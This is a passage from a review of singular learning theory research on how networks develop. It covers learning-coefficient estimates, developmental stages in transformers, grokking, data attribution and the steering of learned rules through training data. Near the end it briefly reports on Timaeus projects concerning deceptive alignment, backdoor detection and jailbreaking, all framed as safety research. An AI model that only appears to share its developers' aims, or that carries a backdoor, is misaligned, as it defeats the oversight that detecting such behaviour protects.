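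A commenter on the launch post asked whether anyone had established phase transitions in networks larger than toy examples. A loss curve often stays flat and then drops steeply, but parts of a network that help only when they work together could produce this shape without one solution overtaking another in the way SLT describes. A co-author of Chen and colleagues' toy-model study replied that, given enough data, a sudden drop in loss has an underlying Bayesian transition if the later solution has a higher learning coefficient than the earlier one. Researchers can test for this by estimating both coefficients. The co-author conceded that nobody had yet established such transitions outside toy models, but was reasonably confident that they existed.

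The discussion also raised a possible failure that the 2023 agenda hadn't listed. Large transitions might be easy to spot without SLT, and the ones that matter for alignment might be so small that studying them would take huge amounts of computing power or much better theory.

### The early experiments

Chen and colleagues studied a network small enough to analyse exactly. It has 18 parameters, compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs, only one of which is active at a time. The weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, and in the main solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. A hexagon, which represents all six, has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher because the hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free.

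Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior and saw the main transition that the theory predicted. Ordinary training moved between the same kinds of polygon, and each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC. This is the clearest evidence that transitions in the posterior and in training are related, but it comes from a tiny network that researchers already knew to change in sudden steps.

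In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved on to two transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict ordinary text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to solve simple regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training and divided each run into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off, so that the LLC mainly rose or mainly fell within each stage. They then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure.

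The language model went through five stages, and the researchers matched four of them to something it had learned. It first learned which tokens (words or pieces of words) tend to follow each other, and then learned common longer sequences. In the third stage, some of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, began to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, induction heads formed and completed the circuit that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The regression model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it had trained on.

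Other training runs divided in similar ways, and measures of curvature didn't show the same clear boundaries in the regression model. But the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for matching changes, using measurements suited to each network, which is weaker evidence than predicting in advance what would form. The stages in which the LLC fell also fail the test from the launch discussion. If a later solution is both simpler and a better fit, the main terms of the free-energy formula favour it at every dataset size, so there is no size at which the posterior should switch. Hoogland and colleagues allowed that the formula's smaller terms might also play a role.

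By February 2024, Hoogland was substantially more confident in the agenda. He reported that the transitions weren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps, and that the team now called them "developmental stages". He didn't expect all structure to form in these stages, but he now thought enough important structure did for the approach to be viable.

This was a weaker claim than the one the programme had set out to test, because the stages could be slow. Wentworth's safety argument depended on changes too sudden for people to extrapolate, so it doesn't apply to slow stages. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), replaced "drives" with "and" in the title and described the evidence for a link as "suggestive". It is still unknown what share of a network's structure forms in stages, since neither transformer experiment measured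 it.

### Outside tests on grokking

Researchers outside Timaeus have used the LLC to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen ones right. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The network learned the training examples almost at once but did badly on unseen sums for a long time. The LLC, which they estimated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved.

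Here the LLC fell, whereas in the toy model it rose as the fit improved. The network already fitted its training data, and it seems to have moved towards a simpler solution that was roughly as good, much as Larsson's analysis would suggest. But a curvature measure also peaked and fell, so the LLC added little information during the transition. Only afterwards did the two measures diverge, with the LLC still falling while the curvature rose.

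The study's evidence for a move towards simplicity is the measured fall in the LLC, which its formulas don't explain on their own. For this network, the general formula for the solution that generalises gives an LLC of 80,896, while the formula for memorising gives at most 27,136. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and a generalising solution that used fewer distinct neurons would have a lower LLC.

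In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tried to predict how long grokking takes. He used a rule from chemistry in which the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked, and their waiting times followed the predicted direction, but the fit was poor. In a second experiment, with 60 toy models of superposition, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive. These results are only weak evidence against singular learning theory (SLT), because SLT gives the free energies of two solutions but not the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada listed a way to estimate that barrier as future work.

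His tests of the LLC estimator may be more informative. The estimates came close to theory for a simple linear network, but for polynomials they were lower than the expected value of about half the number of coefficients. The estimator probably couldn't detect changes in the coefficients that barely affected the loss on his 500 data points. He suggested instead that different polynomials might agree over the limited range of inputs he used, but two different polynomials never agree throughout an interval.

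### When a training example matters

If networks develop in stages, a training example that helps at one stage might do harm at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a project that Hoogland led. Standard methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data give each example one fixed influence. Lee and colleagues instead sampled parameter values near each checkpoint and measured whether the losses on two examples rose and fell together. If they do, extra training on one example should help with the other.

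SLT suggests that this influence should peak when the posterior is evenly split between two solutions. If the first solution has a share π and the second has 1 − π, switching between them changes the losses on both examples, which adds a term proportional to π(1 − π). That factor is 0.25 when the split is even and about 0.05 when it is 95 to 5. The added term is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so a peak could show both that a transition is happening and what it concerns.

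They first tried this on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. When they removed examples only briefly, the effect was greatest if the removal coincided with the predicted peak.

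Lee and colleagues studied influence in Pythia, a family of public language models with saved checkpoints. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to change after about 128 training steps, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Other researchers had found a similar rise and decline in Pythia's induction circuit. Brackets and similar opening and closing marks helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed. In a separate small language model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

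The timed interventions are the strongest part of the study because they show that the measurements predict the effects of changing the data. The Pythia results are correlations between broad classes of token and don't show which internal parts changed. Lee and colleagues named the gap between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as their main theoretical weakness.

### Checking the LLC in larger models

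All this work depends on LLC estimates, and nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) looks for an independent check on the estimates by testing whether models with a higher estimated LLC are harder to compress by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values.

The reason to expect a connection is geometric. Rounding puts the parameters on a grid with spacing h, where each cell has a volume of about h^d and d is the number of parameters. The settings with loss within ε of the minimum fill a volume of about ε^λ. For a cell to fit inside that region, h^d can be no larger than about ε^λ, so each parameter needs roughly (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. This is only an approximation, because a cell with a small enough volume can still be the wrong shape to fit.

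They tested Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounding each checkpoint's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision needed to keep the loss increase to 0.5 rose linearly with the model's LLC, with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

That figure leaves out the checkpoints that didn't fall in the straight part of the curve. Both quantities also tend to grow as a model trains, which makes a strong correlation less surprising. And the theory concerns very small rises, whereas a rise of 0.5 is large. It means giving the correct next token about 40% less probability. Other thresholds did give similar results. The study makes it more likely that the estimates track something real in models of this size, but it doesn't show that their values are correct. Urdshals and colleagues thought the estimates probably differed from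 the true values.

### From observing development to shaping it

The 2023 agenda was mainly about detecting and understanding changes in a network. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reversed the problem and asked which training data would produce a structure the developer wants.

Their method starts with susceptibilities, which measure how much some aspect of a network's structure would respond to a small change in its training data. If dh is the change in the data and dμ is the change in structure, then dμ = χ dh, where χ is a table of susceptibilities. To get a particular dμ, they work backwards with dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect.

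Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a language model of the same 3-million-parameter design as in the 2024 study. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied the weight of those tokens in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four models for each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at zero weight, and formed sooner and more strongly at higher weights. Models with normal weights usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The more useful result is that the measurements found the relevant tokens, since it isn't surprising that a network fails to learn a pattern when its training ignores them. The intervention wasn't perfectly targeted, because giving the tokens zero weight also affected how the model handled numbers and parts of words.

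The second experiment is more relevant to alignment because it involves two rules that fit the training data equally well. A network had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((". The network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting each type of bracket, and only its answers on the omitted sequences would show which rule it had learned.

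The researchers used susceptibilities from 30 trained networks to design two kinds of extra example. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two surplus closing brackets at the end, and were meant to make the nesting rule more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have nearly equal numbers of each bracket, and were meant to make the counting rule more complex. Both rules reject all these examples, so the labels don't favour either rule. The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the missing sequences. In this test, a network scores close to 1 if it checks nesting and close to 0 if it counts brackets.

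| Extra examples | Measured change in the LLC | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Rose for the nesting rule, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | Fell for both rules, most for nesting | 0.497 |

The method correctly predicted which way each set of examples would push the networks, but it was much better at producing the wrong rule than the right one. With the "almost nested" examples, all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" examples pushed networks towards the correct rule, but less strongly. They did so by making nesting simpler, although the aim was to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggested that their changes to the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny ones.

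The method also assumes that ordinary training favours the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. They chose the data once, before training, and left adjusting it during training for later work. They say the connection between these measurements and safety-relevant behaviour needs further study.

### Plans from 2024 and what came of them

Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) describes what became of the four projects in the second Manifund application.

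The first aim was to build evaluations based on an understanding of a model's internals. This led to a project called "singular psychometrics", which Timaeus never published, partly because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas. Some of the remaining work went into the paper *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which tests a measure of complexity but doesn't provide the safety evaluation the project was meant to produce.

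A study of simplicity biases and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, came closest to its original plan. The conceptual part became *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 position paper on how training data shapes a model's structure and generalisation. The applied part continued in *Patterning*. Timaeus says the paper targets biases in reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, but the experiments in the January 2026 version used only small language models and bracket classifiers.

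Timaeus never built its backdoor detector. It reports that someone else detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function, the measure Lee and colleagues used, so the idea seems to have been sound. The team didn't attempt the jailbreaking project either, but it studied related questions about drawing out a model's behaviour in *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026).

None of these papers or progress reports describes using the methods on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Early in 2024, Hoogland hoped to analyse GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by the end of the year. That November, in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), he said Timaeus aimed to scale its tools to frontier models as quickly as possible. The largest model in the published experiments is the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and the researchers only measured its complexity.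 The language models whose development they deliberately changed were about 2,300 times smaller. Estimating susceptibilities takes a lot of computation, so larger models will need more efficient methods. Changing a frontier model's development would also require control over its training data, which outside researchers don't normally have.
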